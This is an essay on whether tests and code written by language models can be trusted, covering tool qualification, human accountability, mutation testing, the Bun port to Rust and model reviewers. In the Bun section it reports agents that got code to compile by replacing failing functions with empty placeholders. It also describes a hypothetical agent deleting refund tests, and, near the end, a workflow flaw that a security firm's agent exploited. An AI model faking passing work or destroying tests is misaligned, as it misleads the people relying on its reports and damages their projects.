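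Another FDA example is closer to the use of language models. A tool records what a user does on screen and turns it into test scripts for production software. The FDA rates this as low risk because the tool runs in a separate test environment and its failure would only disrupt work and delay updates. But a generated test that treats a fault as correct behavior can let a bad update through. A manufacturer that relied on such tests to approve changes to its production system would have to consider that failure too, and might rate the risk differently.

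### When the tool keeps changing

A company can keep one version of a compiler for years and expect it to treat the same code the same way each time. But a language model used over the internet can answer the same request differently each time, and its provider can update or withdraw it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) says that even at the most lenient level of qualification, the plan should include the means of ensuring that the tool is deterministic. These differences from a compiler might still matter less for tests than for code, because that level treats the tool as a black box, so an applicant wouldn't have to show how the model was developed or trained.

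The FAA's 2003 order allows a tool to count as "deterministic" even if its outputs vary, as long as the applicant can show that every possible variation is correct. For example, two versions of a braking test could use different variable names if both set the same 50-millisecond limit. The FAA didn't extend this reading to tools that affect the final program in the aircraft. A language model has trouble meeting even this looser definition, because nobody can list every test it might write, and a test that allowed 80 milliseconds would be wrong.

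A company can remove much of the variation by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers with the same settings each time. Tan argues that such remedies make the output repeatable but do not validate it. For example, the fixed copy might write the 80-millisecond test every time.

Statistics offer another way to justify trust, and Tan includes it for work that recurs in similar form. If each generated test has a chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of seeing no wrong tests among *n* independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

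(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so for small p, **p ≈ 3/n**

The carmaker would need to check about 3,000 tests against the requirements and find no errors to claim an error rate below one in 1,000. At ten minutes per test, that would take 500 hours. Even at an error rate of one in 1,000, a set of sixty tests would have about a 6% chance of containing a faulty test. The result would apply only to the configuration the carmaker sampled, so a new version of the model would need a new sample.

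*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) makes the same complaint about qualification in general, noting that each new version of a tool needs requalification, which is slow and expensive, while language models change rapidly. Other tools have this problem too. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that uses mathematical methods to look for faults in code, says that each release that changes the program's capabilities may require requalification. But the developers of such a program know what they changed. The FAA's order calls for an analysis of how any change to a qualified tool affects the product, and a customer whose model provider doesn't disclose its changes would struggle to do that analysis.

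### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Regulators and standards bodies have concentrated on AI inside the product. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, and the engineering society SAE are preparing ED-324, a standard for developing machine-learning components for aviation. Tan describes it as still a draft in October 2026, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target date. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has also proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. A standard for onboard machine learning wouldn't necessarily settle whether an engineer can rely on tests that a language model wrote and no one has read.

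*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes adapting standards to models that write safety-critical code, perhaps by requiring developers to monitor a model's confidence. This would help only if models tended to be less confident in their wrong answers. A model that had copied the 80-millisecond figure from the code might well be highly confident in it even if it was wrong.

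Tan treats the model as untrusted and assigns a form of assurance to each piece of work. This can be a fixed automatic check, statistical acceptance, a human decision, the use of an established tool, or the exclusion of AI. Tan tried this on a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, dividing the analysis into 17 pieces of work. An AI-generated program for drawing the part passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that they would stay the same in a more detailed calculation, so the procedure required an engineer to judge them instead of recording a pass. Tan ran the trial himself and doesn't claim that it shows the wing part is safe.

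*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at CLEARSY, a railway software company. Engineers there had Anthropic's model Claude draft formal rules from the specifications of the European Train Control System. A solver applies the rules to data about the track, and an engineer reviews each artefact the model wrote. CLEARSY already required review by someone other than the designer, and it extended that practice to the model.

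On a dataset with deliberately planted errors, 28 of 42 rules passed and seven failed, each failure matching a planted error. The solver reported that the other seven had nothing in the data to check, rather than marking them as passed. The solver can't check whether a rule matches the specification's intended meaning, so the engineers review the rules as well. Claude's mistakes included confusing a position on one stretch of track with a position on the whole line, and writing a scenario file that looked valid but wouldn't load in the simulator. These mistakes were caught, but the engineers haven't yet published how many artefacts the reviewers accepted or rejected, and that count wouldn't include the errors the reviewers missed.

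*Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a pilot in which the automotive supplier AUMOVIO gave developers a model that writes and checks code. Developers used the checking function most, and also ran it on existing code. They preferred the faster configuration, and they didn't fully trust the output even though it had scored well.

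## The view that a person must always answer for the output

A carmaker that qualifies a test generator may stop reading the tests it writes. If one of those tests turns out to accept a brake that takes 80 milliseconds, somebody still has to explain how the car passed. In *Principles of Responsible Work* (second version, 18 May 2026), James Bach, Jon Bach and Michael Bolton argue that a person must always give that explanation, and that a business should know who it will be before anything goes wrong. James Bach also wrote about the subject in "Responsible Tester", a post from January 2014, and in "Responsible Quality Engineering", published on 22 September 2026.

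### The argument in five steps

With "accountable" in place of their word "responsible", the argument runs as follows.

1. A business depends on services such as sales, accounting and customer support. Any of them can fail, and the business must be able to notice the failure and recover.
2. Each service therefore needs a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, who is reasonably competent, prepared and accountable for it.
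3. A tool can't be that person, because it lacks the capacity to be accountable.
4. An AI agent is a tool that some natural person is always operating, even if nobody watches it run.
5. The operator is therefore accountable for whatever the agent does.

The first four steps establish at most that some person is accountable. Concluding that this person is the operator requires a further assumption, that whoever uses a tool answers for its results. People usually treat tools this way, but there are exceptions. A carpenter answers for a badly cut door, but if the saw blade shatters because of a flaw in the steel, the manufacturer is accountable too. Bach and colleagues partly accept this, since they mention that employers can be liable for their staff and that EU product liability law limits what a vendor can disclaim. Their conclusion is more plausible if it means that the operator is always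 accountable but not always the only one who is.

People normally trace a machine's error to whoever designed or controlled it. Some philosophers would object that a system that learns can do things nobody specified or foresaw, so it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for them. This objection is stronger against blame than against accountability. If an agent unexpectedly deletes half of a shop's refund tests, the tester who started it may have done nothing wrong, but she can still be the person who has to find out what happened and restore them.

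### Why a tool can't be accountable

Bach and colleagues describe capacity as both legal and social. A child lacks it, and an adult can lose it, as when an airline pilot hasn't slept enough. Bach and colleagues also require the accountable person to act in good faith, and they consider it meaningless to say that a tool does so.

In *Responsibility is the Human Moat* (2026), Bach illustrates the legal part of the argument with an example from his own life. He left school at 16 to program video games but was too young to enter into a binding contract with his employer. He became an "emancipated minor" under California law so that he could be held responsible for a breach of contract, but no such status exists for an AI tool.

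The story also shows a weakness in the legal argument. Bach could program just as well before California changed his legal status by emancipating him. A legislature could in principle create a legal status for agents too, perhaps with compulsory insurance, and an insurer might then pay the shop's customers their missing €2.70.

That would settle who pays, but not who explains the error and corrects it. A model can write a plausible explanation of the €24.30 test and a corrected version, but it doesn't owe anyone either, and nothing happens to it if the explanation is false. Bach and colleagues treat this as a case of moral hazard, the tendency to behave recklessly when someone else bears the consequences. They argue that a model suffers no consequences and has no rational concern for its own well-being to restrain it. This is a better reason than the legal one, because neither a new statute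 nor a more accurate model would remove it.

If exhaustion removes capacity, as the example of the tired pilot suggests, a tester who has to approve eighty tests in one afternoon may lack it too. Yet Bach and colleagues say that the operator "always" bears responsibility. Both claims can be true if the tester still owes an explanation. But if she lacked capacity, the shop failed to supply the competent and prepared person that the service needs, so her manager owes an explanation as well.

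### What the operator has to do

The operator must assure that the work is good enough and can't "merely prompt and pray", as Bach and colleagues put it. They require the operator to:

- be skilled in using the tool;
- be prepared to use it in that particular context;
- be alert to risks, anomalies and defects in the work;
- anticipate interruptions to the services that the work depends on;
- feel able to reject or repair anything the AI does, and really have the power to do so;
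- avoid or reduce the special hazards of operating AI.

For the refund tests, skill includes knowing that a model given only the code may copy the code's faults into its tests. Preparation includes having read the refund policy. If the model's provider has an outage on the day the shop changes its discount rules, the tester needs another way to test the new rules.

The requirement about power has two parts because a tester can have one without the other. The shop's software may have a "reject" button that she doesn't dare press, since the release date is fixed and her manager has made his expectations clear. Or she may feel free to object, but the system releases the new version anyway. In either case, she would be a scapegoat in their sense.

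Bach and colleagues list several hazards that can gradually make a competent operator less competent. People who do their own work learn about it as they go, so they can answer questions about it by the time they finish. A model can produce work faster than its operator can study it, and Bach and colleagues call the resulting backlog "cognitive debt". If the tester had written the eighty refund tests herself, she could explain why each expected amount is right. When the model writes them, she still has eighty explanations to work out, and the backlog grows if it writes another eighty next week. She may also lose her ability to judge such tests through lack of practice, which Bach and colleagues call atrophy. Or she may accept whatever the model gives her, which they call surrender and consider a complete abdication of responsibility.

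The evidence cited for cognitive debt is an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues on people writing essays with ChatGPT, a task quite different from testing software. The simpler claim that output can be produced faster than people can examine it needs less support. *Duty of Care* (Klain, 2026) makes this claim about systems that produce tests and increasingly judge the results as well, so that each additional layer of automation can hide more assumptions.

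### Responsibility rather than quality

People usually defend human oversight by pointing to models' mistakes. In TechRadar's *How AI is transforming the role of test engineers*, for example, the chair of a testing committee at ETSI, a European standards body, argues that faster delivery without oversight can create a false sense of assurance. On that argument, the need for oversight should shrink as models improve.

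Bach and colleagues think the question should be whose problem it is when something goes wrong, who will make it right, and who bears the risk, rather than how good the output is. They compare judging by quality to preferring an absolute monarchy as long as the cost of living is low and most people are enjoying themselves. They therefore consider human oversight a requirement of ethical business "even with highly reliable AI". They also doubt that the AI is that reliable, because a model that can do excellent work may not do it every time, and testing it enough to find out how often it fails is often too expensive.

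The review-cost rule shows how far this view differs from matching review to the stakes. In the earlier example, reviewing the refund tests cost €400 and caught 60% of errors, each of which would cost €200,000. Suppose a better model makes such an error in only one batch out of 1,000. Review would prevent an average loss of €120 per batch (0.001 × 0.6 × €200,000), less than the €400 it costs, so under the rule the shop would skip it. But the one bad batch would still cost the shop €200,000, and its customers would still want an explanation.

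This supports the claim that someone must remain accountable however reliable the model becomes, but it doesn't show that someone must keep reading the output. Few programmers read the machine instructions that a compiler produces, yet they still answer for the program. Whether Bach and colleagues ask for more than accountability depends on what they mean by oversight. They say an operator needn't monitor an agent in real time, so oversight can't mean watching everything, but it must at least mean that someone would notice a failure and could act on it. For a very reliable model, someone might only need to check a random sample occasionally and read customer complaints.

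### The productivity paradox

Even a tester who accepts this view has a reason to be careless. Using AI responsibly takes considerable time and effort on many tasks, but AI is productive only if it saves them. Bach and colleagues conclude that "to maximize perceived AI productivity, we will be rewarded for using AI irresponsibly." James Bach calls this the AI productivity paradox, and the three describe it as their central concern about AI.

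The word "perceived" is important. Suppose again that the tester would charge €1,000 to write the eighty refund tests by hand, €400 to review the model's tests by working out every refund, and €20 for a glance that catches nothing.

| | Careful review | Glance |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tester's time | €400 | €20 |
| Apparent saving over writing by hand | €600 | €980 |
| Average loss from remaining errors | €4,000 | €10,000 |
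| Total average cost | €4,400 | €10,020 |

A manager who sees only the first two rows will prefer the tester who glances, because both testers deliver eighty passing tests and she delivers hers sooner. The other two rows are averages that nobody can observe on the day, and the €24.30 test may go unnoticed for months.

With these figures, careful use still takes less labor than writing the tests by hand. The paradox therefore shows only that careless use looks more productive to anyone who measures speed, not that responsible use is always unproductive. It applies less to work that is quick to judge, such as a list of test ideas, and most where good review is slow. *ai generated tests as ceremony* (2026) describes effective code review in general as a concentrated effort, very different from a quick scan of dozens of files followed by "LGTM" (looks good to me).

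A survey of software quality by Tricentis, which sells testing tools, gives some support to the idea that managers reward speed over care. It covered more than 2,500 senior leaders and software developers. According to Raconteur's *Why software quality is the next boardroom risk*, six in ten organisations deploy untested code. Accidental lapses were a major factor the year before, but respondents now said that teams knowingly released untested code because leaders pressed them to deliver faster and they had so much to validate. Tricentis profits if companies worry about this, and the survey doesn't show whether those teams were rewarded. But it suggests that many of the people who would have to resist the pressure are familiar with it.

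Bach and colleagues also expect the paradox to make it unclear who is accountable. When an error is found, the manager can blame the tester for bad work, and the tester can blame the manager for rushing her. Both complaints have some merit, but they can also be used as excuses.

### Light review and "slop-coded" tools

This view doesn't require the tester to review everything with equal care. Bach and colleagues say that the skill and effort needed to operate a tool generally depend partly on how much output it produces and how obscure that output is. She can glance at the test ideas, try the log-search script on a day with a known failed payment, and work out the refunds one by one. If any of these turns out to be wrong, she still has to explain what she did and help correct it, though a bad test idea may need only a one-sentence explanation.

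James Bach does much the same in his own work. His rules in *Is There Something in Your "I"?* (2025) allow him to have a model make prototypes and throwaway tools, which he considers fast and fairly safe. He warns, though, that models sometimes invent the name of a software library, and an attacker can publish malware under that name. Even a script that the tester soon deletes could therefore do lasting damage. He is stricter about tools that themselves rely on AI. He won't depend on one unless he knows that someone has tested it deeply, especially if it processes a lot of data and its answers are hard to verify. Asking a model to read a week of logs and report the failed payments would break that rule. Asking it for a script that searches the logs might not, because the tester can run the script on data where she already knows the answer.

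Bach calls these tools "slop-coded". In *"Slop Coding" and Responsible Testers* (2025), he explains that if he simply said he had created a tool, people might expect him to stand behind it when he isn't in a position to. His example is "I slop-coded a tool to detect memory leaks", and he means the phrase as a reminder to himself as much as to others.

This need not conflict with the later *Principles*, which requires anyone who uses AI to do their work to be ready to stand by that work. A tester can stand by a report without vouching for every tool behind it. If she writes "my slop-coded script found no failed payments", her statement is true even if the script missed some, whereas writing "no payments failed" vouches for the script, whether or not she tested it.

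### "I'm in charge"

Some people describe AI as a partner and say that they remain in charge, the ideas are theirs, and the model only does the wordsmithing. Bach replies, "Good luck expecting anyone to believe that." He says he can't know who did the work unless he watches, and he isn't going to take the time. He gives the benefit of the doubt only to people with a strong reputation for original work, and he expects others to become equally suspicious.

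His reply is about credibility, which a person can lose while remaining fully accountable. The tester's manager might not believe that she designed the refund tests, but she still has to explain them. For software, asking questions is also an easier way to find out whether someone is in charge than watching them work. The manager can pick one of the eighty tests and ask the tester why the expected refund is that amount. She can answer if she has checked the tests against the policy, but probably not if she has only approved them.

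Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, sets a similar test for people who run coding agents. For every change an agent makes, someone must be able to describe it precisely, justify its safety and explain what a mistake would lead to. Osmani thinks an organisation is unlikely to ask for the agents' work without such a person. The Tricentis survey gives reason to doubt that, since many organisations seem willing to release code without good evidence that it is safe.

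The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, quoted by Willison (2025), says that the right kind of AI depends partly on how essential human responsibility is to the task. Her remark suggests that the ability to explain should influence which tool a person uses. A judge has to ground a decision in law, so she needs a system that retrieves specific, documented cases rather than inventing them. By the same reasoning, the tester would be better off with a tool that shows the clause of the refund policy behind each expected amount, because she could check the clause and later cite it.

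### Who is the operator?

In the example so far, one tester wrote the prompt, ran the model and approved the result. In a larger company, different people often do these tasks. Suppose a platform engineer sets up an agent that writes tests whenever code changes. A developer changes the refund function and starts the agent with one click. The agent writes the €24.30 test, and the tester approves it.

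| Person | Decision | How the error could have been prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Platform engineer | What the agent can read | By giving it the refund policy |
| Developer | When to run the agent, and on what code | By telling it what the refund should be |
| Tester | Whether to accept the tests | By working out €27 and rejecting the test |

Bach and colleagues don't define "operator" precisely enough to show whether it means the developer, the engineer or the tester. In ordinary language, the developer operated the agent. But Bach and colleagues also require an operator to have skill in using the agent and the power to reject its work. The engineer probably has the most skill, and the tester has the power to reject. If the agent runs on a nightly schedule, the developer may not know it has run.

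Their principles do give the company a way to avoid the problem. People can take, share, decline or delegate responsibility if there is a clear and reasonable protocol for it, and a business without one is open to accusations of negligence or breach of contract. The company could decide that the engineer answers for the agent's configuration, the developer for the refund function and the tester for the tests she approves. It should also name someone to answer for how the three jobs fit together. Otherwise the engineer can truthfully say that the agent worked as configured, the developer that he isn't a tester, and the tester that she assumed the agent had read the policy.

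If the operator is always accountable, the tester's right to decline doesn't let her approve the tests while disclaiming responsibility for them. She has to withhold approval or tell the shop plainly that she hasn't checked them.

So the claim that the operator is always accountable is more a reason to decide who is accountable before an error happens than a rule for finding the right person afterward. That is still useful, but it depends on people accepting the roles they are given. Andrew Robins, who commented on Bach's post, has been urging testers to take responsibility for nearly 25 years and reports "only limited local success".

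### Can a company be accountable when no employee is?

Suppose the platform engineer has left, nobody has taken over the agent, and the shop has no protocol. Customers can still write to the shop, which can apologise, refund each of them €2.70 and correct the function. To the customers, who neither know nor care which employee was in charge of the agent, the shop has then explained the outcome and put it right. A company may even be better placed than an individual to respond this way, since it has more money and will still be there after an employee leaves.

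A company can only act through people, so someone has to calculate the repayments and write the apology, but the directors can appoint that person after the complaint arrives. This is an exception to the claim that every service must have an accountable person from the start, at least if accountability only concerns what happens after a failure.

Bach and colleagues also want someone to notice failures, and the exception is much harder to justify on that ground. Until the first complaint, it was nobody's job to check whether the agent's tests agreed with the refund policy. A company without named individuals can therefore make amends for the errors it learns of, but it's badly placed to find the rest. It can also use the system to avoid answering for errors at all. Bach and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes grossly unfair decisions on home loans, while its owners successfully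 plead that the bias shocked them.

Naming one employee can hide responsibility too, if the real cause was a deadline someone else set. Perhaps for this reason, Bach and colleagues give businesses duties of their own, including keeping clear lines of responsibility, making sure the people in charge are competent and ready, and overseeing delegated work. The simplest way to combine these ideas is to hold the company accountable to its customers and particular people accountable within the company.

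### Does a warning discharge the duty?

Bach and colleagues don't think a responsible person has to disclose the use of AI, because people use all kinds of tools in their work and it would be strange to mention every one. James Bach's five rules in *Humans In The Way* (2026) include not acknowledging AI when it helps him. Another rule is that no AI drafts any text for a signed work of which he is the lead author, so the help he leaves out is mostly with developing or criticising ideas.

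Anyone who can't assure that the AI's work is good enough has a duty to warn the client that the service is unreliable. Calling a tool "slop-coded" is a warning of this kind. It means that the tool hasn't been tested systematically, which is more useful to know than that a model wrote it.

Bach and colleagues cite ChatGPT as an example of an "irresponsible service", since OpenAI tells customers that they use it at their own risk. It can be acceptable to offer or use an unreliable service on these terms, and a customer can still work responsibly with it by supervising the output. They add that an employee whose company disclaims every warranty is still responsible for his work, at least to his employer.

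How much a warning achieves depends on who receives it. If the tester tells her manager that the log-search script is slop-coded, he can ask for a second check before relying on the result, or knowingly accept the risk. She has then met her duty not to mislead him, though she still has to help if the result turns out to be wrong. If the manager tells the finance director only "no failed payments", he should answer for leaving out the warning. A notice at the bottom of the website saying that AI helped to test the refund system wouldn't let the shop's customers check anything or recover the €2.70 they are short.

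General disclaimers may not reach the people they are meant for. A reader who shared the *Principles* with his testing team told Bach that some colleagues were learning about AI companies' terms of use for the first time and were stunned by how far the disclaimers went. This is one anecdote, but professional testers have more reason than most people to check whether a tool comes with any promise that it works.

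## The view that automated checks can replace reading

Bach and colleagues let an operator leave an agent unwatched if somebody would notice a failure and could act on it. Some programmers think automated checks can do most of the noticing. On 23 July 2026, Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on writing readable programs, posted on X that he read none of the code his agents wrote, because that was the only way to benefit from their productivity. Instead he surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints", including unit tests, mutation testing, quality metrics and Gherkin tests (plain-language examples of what a program should do that a tool can run). Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, quotes Martin as having "very high confidence" in code that has passed all of them.

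Martin had been moving toward this view for months. Codeminer42's *Stop Reading AI Code. Start Measuring It. (A Rails Playbook.)* describes a post of 14 April in which he urged people to stop reviewing AI-written code line by line and instead measure test coverage, module size, dependencies between modules, and the number of separate paths through the code. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing his practice to not reviewing the binary a compiler produces, and saying he had learned to trust a properly constrained AI "within limits".

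A practical reason to replace reading with automated checks is to save time. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) reports the main findings of a software retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks, the first of which is that verification has replaced code generation as the bottleneck. If people spend most of their time checking, automating the checks saves more time than a faster model would.

### What Martin still reads

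Within a month, Martin was describing something less extreme. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026), a newsletter from an automation company, follows his posts. On 19 August, Martin wrote that he "barely" looked at the code and that controlling the agents took a lot of hard, focused work. Five days later he described his routine. He runs the program, an agent diagnoses the problems, and another step fixes them. An agent then audits the fixes and repairs whatever the audit found. He advises people to read the audit very carefully, especially where it lists gaps and things the agent did not do.

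Martin also estimated that agents made him about five times as productive, after all the checks, although he sees them do small tasks ten to twenty times faster than he could. If both estimates are right and the small tasks are typical, checking and rework take between half and three-quarters of his time. He therefore still spends time on verification, by building checks and reading reports.

On 12 October, Seemann wrote that Martin had "walked back on his harness use", meaning his use of tools and checks around an agent. Seemann doesn't describe what Martin changed, so this isn't evidence that Martin went back to reading code, but it does make Martin's July post a poor guide to how he works now. Other programmers still defend the view that automated checks can replace reading. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by a programmer who started in 1981, says Martin is right.

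### Why reading isn't the only evidence

Seemann first reacted to Martin's post by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then decided this was an old programmer's reflex. People write code believing it does one thing when it does another, and others read and approve it. He cites research that ranks code review among the more effective ways of finding faults, but even careful reviewers miss some.

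Seemann sees software engineering as essentially a way to get rapid feedback on predictions that could turn out false. For example, a shop can test the prediction "A customer who paid €27 for an item gets €27 back" without anyone reading the refund code. Automated tests have gaps too, and Seemann says the most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write each test before the code it tests, is failing to write a test. But he thinks it unreasonable to demand perfection from a process without human readers when the process with readers never achieved it. As with self-driving cars, he argues, the new process only has to be better than the old one. He sees no inherent barrier to this, though he doesn't claim that it has happened yet.

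That is a fair standard, but showing that it has been met requires error rates for both processes on similar work. Martin's confidence does not provide those rates, nor do the good results that Seemann says users of agent teams report. Reading and testing also find different problems. Someone reading the refund function might notice that it writes customers' card numbers to a log file, which tests of refund amounts would not reveal.

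The comparison with a compiler is less convincing. A compiler's job is to preserve the meaning that the programming language defines for each statement, whereas a model has to fill the gaps in a written request. Thoughtworks' *Should we still design code for humans?* (2026) rejects the idea that specifications are simply the next layer above code, and argues that people still have to work at the level of the code to get well-designed software. Its author admits to a conflict of interest, as a programmer explaining why programming is still needed.

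### Mutation testing on the refund function

Martin's list includes mutation testing, which checks the tests themselves. SitePoint's *Mutation Testing with Mutant* explains it by imagining a colleague assigned to put defects into tested code. If he can add a defect without making any test fail, a test is missing. A mutation testing tool does this automatically.

Suppose that the online shop has corrected its refund function, which now calculates

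refund = price × number returned × (1 − discount)

The shop has two tests. In test A, a customer returns one €30 item bought at a 10% discount and should get €27 back. In test B, a customer returns one €20 item bought without a discount and should get €20 back. The two tests run the whole formula, so coverage is 100%. The tool then makes one small change to the formula, runs both tests, restores the formula and makes the next change. Programmers call each altered version a mutant and say the tests have "killed" it if at least one fails.

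| Deliberate fault | Test A | Test B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + discount in place of 1 − discount | €33.00, fails | €20.00, passes | Killed |
| Divide by (1 − discount) | €33.33, fails | €20.00, passes | Killed |
| Divide the price by the number returned | €27.00, passes | €20.00, passes | Survives |

The third mutant survives because both tests cover the return of a single item, and dividing by one gives the same answer as multiplying by one. A customer who returned two of the €30 items should get €54, but under this mutant she would get €13.50, and both tests would still pass. The mutant's survival shows that no test covers a return of more than one item. Adding test C, which checks that returning two items gives a refund of €54, kills the mutant and raises the mutation score from two out of three to three out of three.

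Real tools make more changes than this even to small programs. *Mutation testing by example* runs one on a program that controls a cat door. The tool makes 14 mutants and the tests kill 13, for a score of 92.86%. A surviving mutant doesn't always mean a test is missing, since some changes don't affect what a program does.

An agent can use mutation testing results to improve its own tests. Minudel (2026) reports in *How I added mutation testing to my loop* that letting the agent write tests after the code, then applying mutation testing, worked as well as making it write each test first, and used less time and computing. This is one consultant's experience with his own projects.

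Now go back to the original fault, where the function takes the discount off twice:

refund = price × number returned × (1 − discount) × (1 − discount)

A model reads this code and writes tests A, B and C to match, so they require €24.30, €20 and €48.60. All three kinds of change in the table now make a test fail, and the mutation score is perfect. A fourth mutant might delete the second discount. The function would then return €27, the correct amount, and test A would fail because it requires €24.30. The tool would record another killed mutant, counting the correction of the fault as a fault that the tests had caught.

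Mutation testing therefore measures whether the tests would fail if the code's behavior changed. It can't show that the original behavior was correct. Martin treats it as one constraint among many. The shop's tester has a harder problem, because she has to check the eighty refund tests themselves, and the bad one would pass mutation testing, the best-known automatic check on tests.

### When the code and its tests share a mistake

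In *Recent Changes*, Fowler (2026) calls automated testing problematic now that AI agents write both the production code and the tests. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, which describes a set of automatic checks around an agent, raises the related reservation that although the tool computes the test results mechanically, a model generated the test suite.

The experiments by Charoosaei, Zhao and their colleagues showed that this can go wrong when a model copies a fault from code it can see. A misunderstanding shared by the code and the tests can do the same harm, even if the model writes the tests without seeing the code. If an agent misreads the refund policy and concludes that a discount applies again on return, it may write a function that pays €24.30 and, separately, a test that requires €24.30.

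A short calculation shows why more tests may not help. Let *p* be the chance that the code contains a fault, *s* the share of faults that come from a misunderstanding the tests repeat, and *m* the chance that the tests miss any other fault. The chance that a fault gets through is

**p × (s + (1 − s) × m)**

In an invented example, the code has a fault 5% of the time (p). The tests miss 10% of faults (m), except those that come from a misunderstanding shared by the code and the tests, which they always miss. If no faults come from shared misunderstandings, a fault gets through 0.5% of the time. If half do, the figure is 2.75%, more than five times as high. Even if the agent wrote thousands more tests and brought m down to zero, 2.5% would remain. With p unchanged, only a lower share of faults from shared misunderstandings (s) would reduce it further.

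Seemann has raised a different objection. In his October article he says he used to be sceptical of having agents write tests and review each other's work. He had argued that people trust a test partly because they have seen it fail. A programmer who writes a test before the feature exists expects it to fail, and runs it to check. If it passes, something is wrong with the test. A model that writes tests for finished code skips this step, so nobody would notice a test that compares a value with itself and can never fail. He regarded tests written this way as a ceremony that makes people feel good but gives them little protection.

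As a remedy, he suggested breaking the code on purpose, watching the test fail, and then restoring the code. This is mutation testing done by hand, so Martin's constraints address much of the objection. But seeing a test fail doesn't show whether its expected value is right, and Willison's request for a test that fails without the change has the same limitation.

Some experienced programmers have stopped asking agents to write tests first. In *Practices I Abandoned with Agents*, Tornhill (2026) explains that he gave up test-driven development after 25 years because its small steps suit human thinking, and forcing an agent through them loses many of the benefits. He had always seen it mainly as a way to design code, with verification as a side effect, so his reasons have little relevance to how much to trust the resulting tests.

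Passing tests can overstate correctness even without a shared mistake. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) cites the EvalPlus evaluation, in which models scored lower on programming problems when researchers applied stricter test cases. Stricter tests still need correct expected answers.

### The port of Bun

The strongest case for automated checks comes from a project where the right answers were already known. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. He wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days in May 2026, supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000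 at list prices and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used a model it had not yet released. He therefore had an interest in the result, and better tools than outsiders could get at the time.

The main oracle was Bun's own test suite. It was written in TypeScript, so it could run against either version, and on one Linux system it made 1,386,826 comparisons with expected results. Sumner says he skipped or deleted none of the tests and checked by hand that they were running. The old Zig code was a second oracle, because the new code was meant to do the same thing, line by line where possible. People had settled the expected results before the port began, so the tests could catch model-written code based on a wrong idea of what Bun was for.

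For most of the project's 11 days, Sumner monitored the agents' output for problems, and he read a lot of the new code side by side with the old. When he told the agents to get all the parts of the program to compile, they replaced functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions and had reviewing agents reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround.

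All the tests passed on six combinations of operating system and processor before he merged the new code. Afterwards the team found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, the expression inside an assertion always runs in Zig, but Rust leaves it out of release builds when the programmer uses a debug assertion. One such expression also updated a list of files, so a feature that reloads changed web pages worked in the developers' debug builds but broke for some users.

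Another regression came from a placeholder number that nobody had replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit. The regression also exposed an old error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. An oracle based on the old program's behaviour can't detect errors copied from that program.

Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only the regressions that people had found by July. The team also completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and began fuzzing Bun's parsers (running them on huge numbers of unusual inputs). After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, some of which may be for faults older than the port. People review those fixes before accepting them. When the tests first passed, Sumner was confident enough to merge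 the Rust version and commit to it, but not yet to release it.

The shop has nothing comparable for its refund function. If it were translating a correct function into another language, it could use its old tests in the same way. For a new function, or an old one that takes the discount off twice, somebody still has to specify that the correct refund is €27.

### Models as reviewers

Sumner assigned at least two reviewing agents to each agent that wrote code. The reviewers ran the same model but received only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer found that code which had compiled and looked plausible would free a piece of memory while a library was still using it, then free it again.

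That is good evidence that a model can find serious faults in another copy's work, but it gives no detection rate. The system missed at least the 19 regressions, which remained after reviewing agents had examined every line and the tests had passed. Nobody knows how many faults the reviewers would have found without the compiler, the tests and the old code to compare with.

Martin's auditing agent often finds things to fix, and after the fixes the same model almost always passes the work. The fixes may have been good, or the model may have already listed everything it could detect. Martin can't determine which from a second audit by the same model.

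Goldsmith would treat all such reviews as advice. He reserves the word "interlock" for a check that can block a change, always gives the same result for the same change, and whose result can't be changed by argument. The term comes from the guards that stop industrial machines. A test or a mutation score can qualify, but a model's review can't. On Goldsmith's view, Martin is right to read the audit himself.

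Goldsmith's main example is a breach at the data company Snowflake. On 18 June 2026 a change co-authored by GitHub's Copilot Autofix left an automated workflow accepting text from strangers without cleaning it first. Five days later an agent run by the security firm Wiz exploited this to get read access to internal engineering and security projects. Snowflake repaired the workflow the same day and found no other intruder. Wiz couldn't establish whether Autofix had introduced the flaw or only missed it while reviewing, so the breach may be an example of automated review failing.

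Goldsmith offers a short script that would have blocked the change, but he wrote it after the breach, when he knew which line to look for. Automated checks are very reliable at finding faults that someone has anticipated, while a reader has at least some chance of noticing an unanticipated one.

### Getting the expected answer from somewhere else

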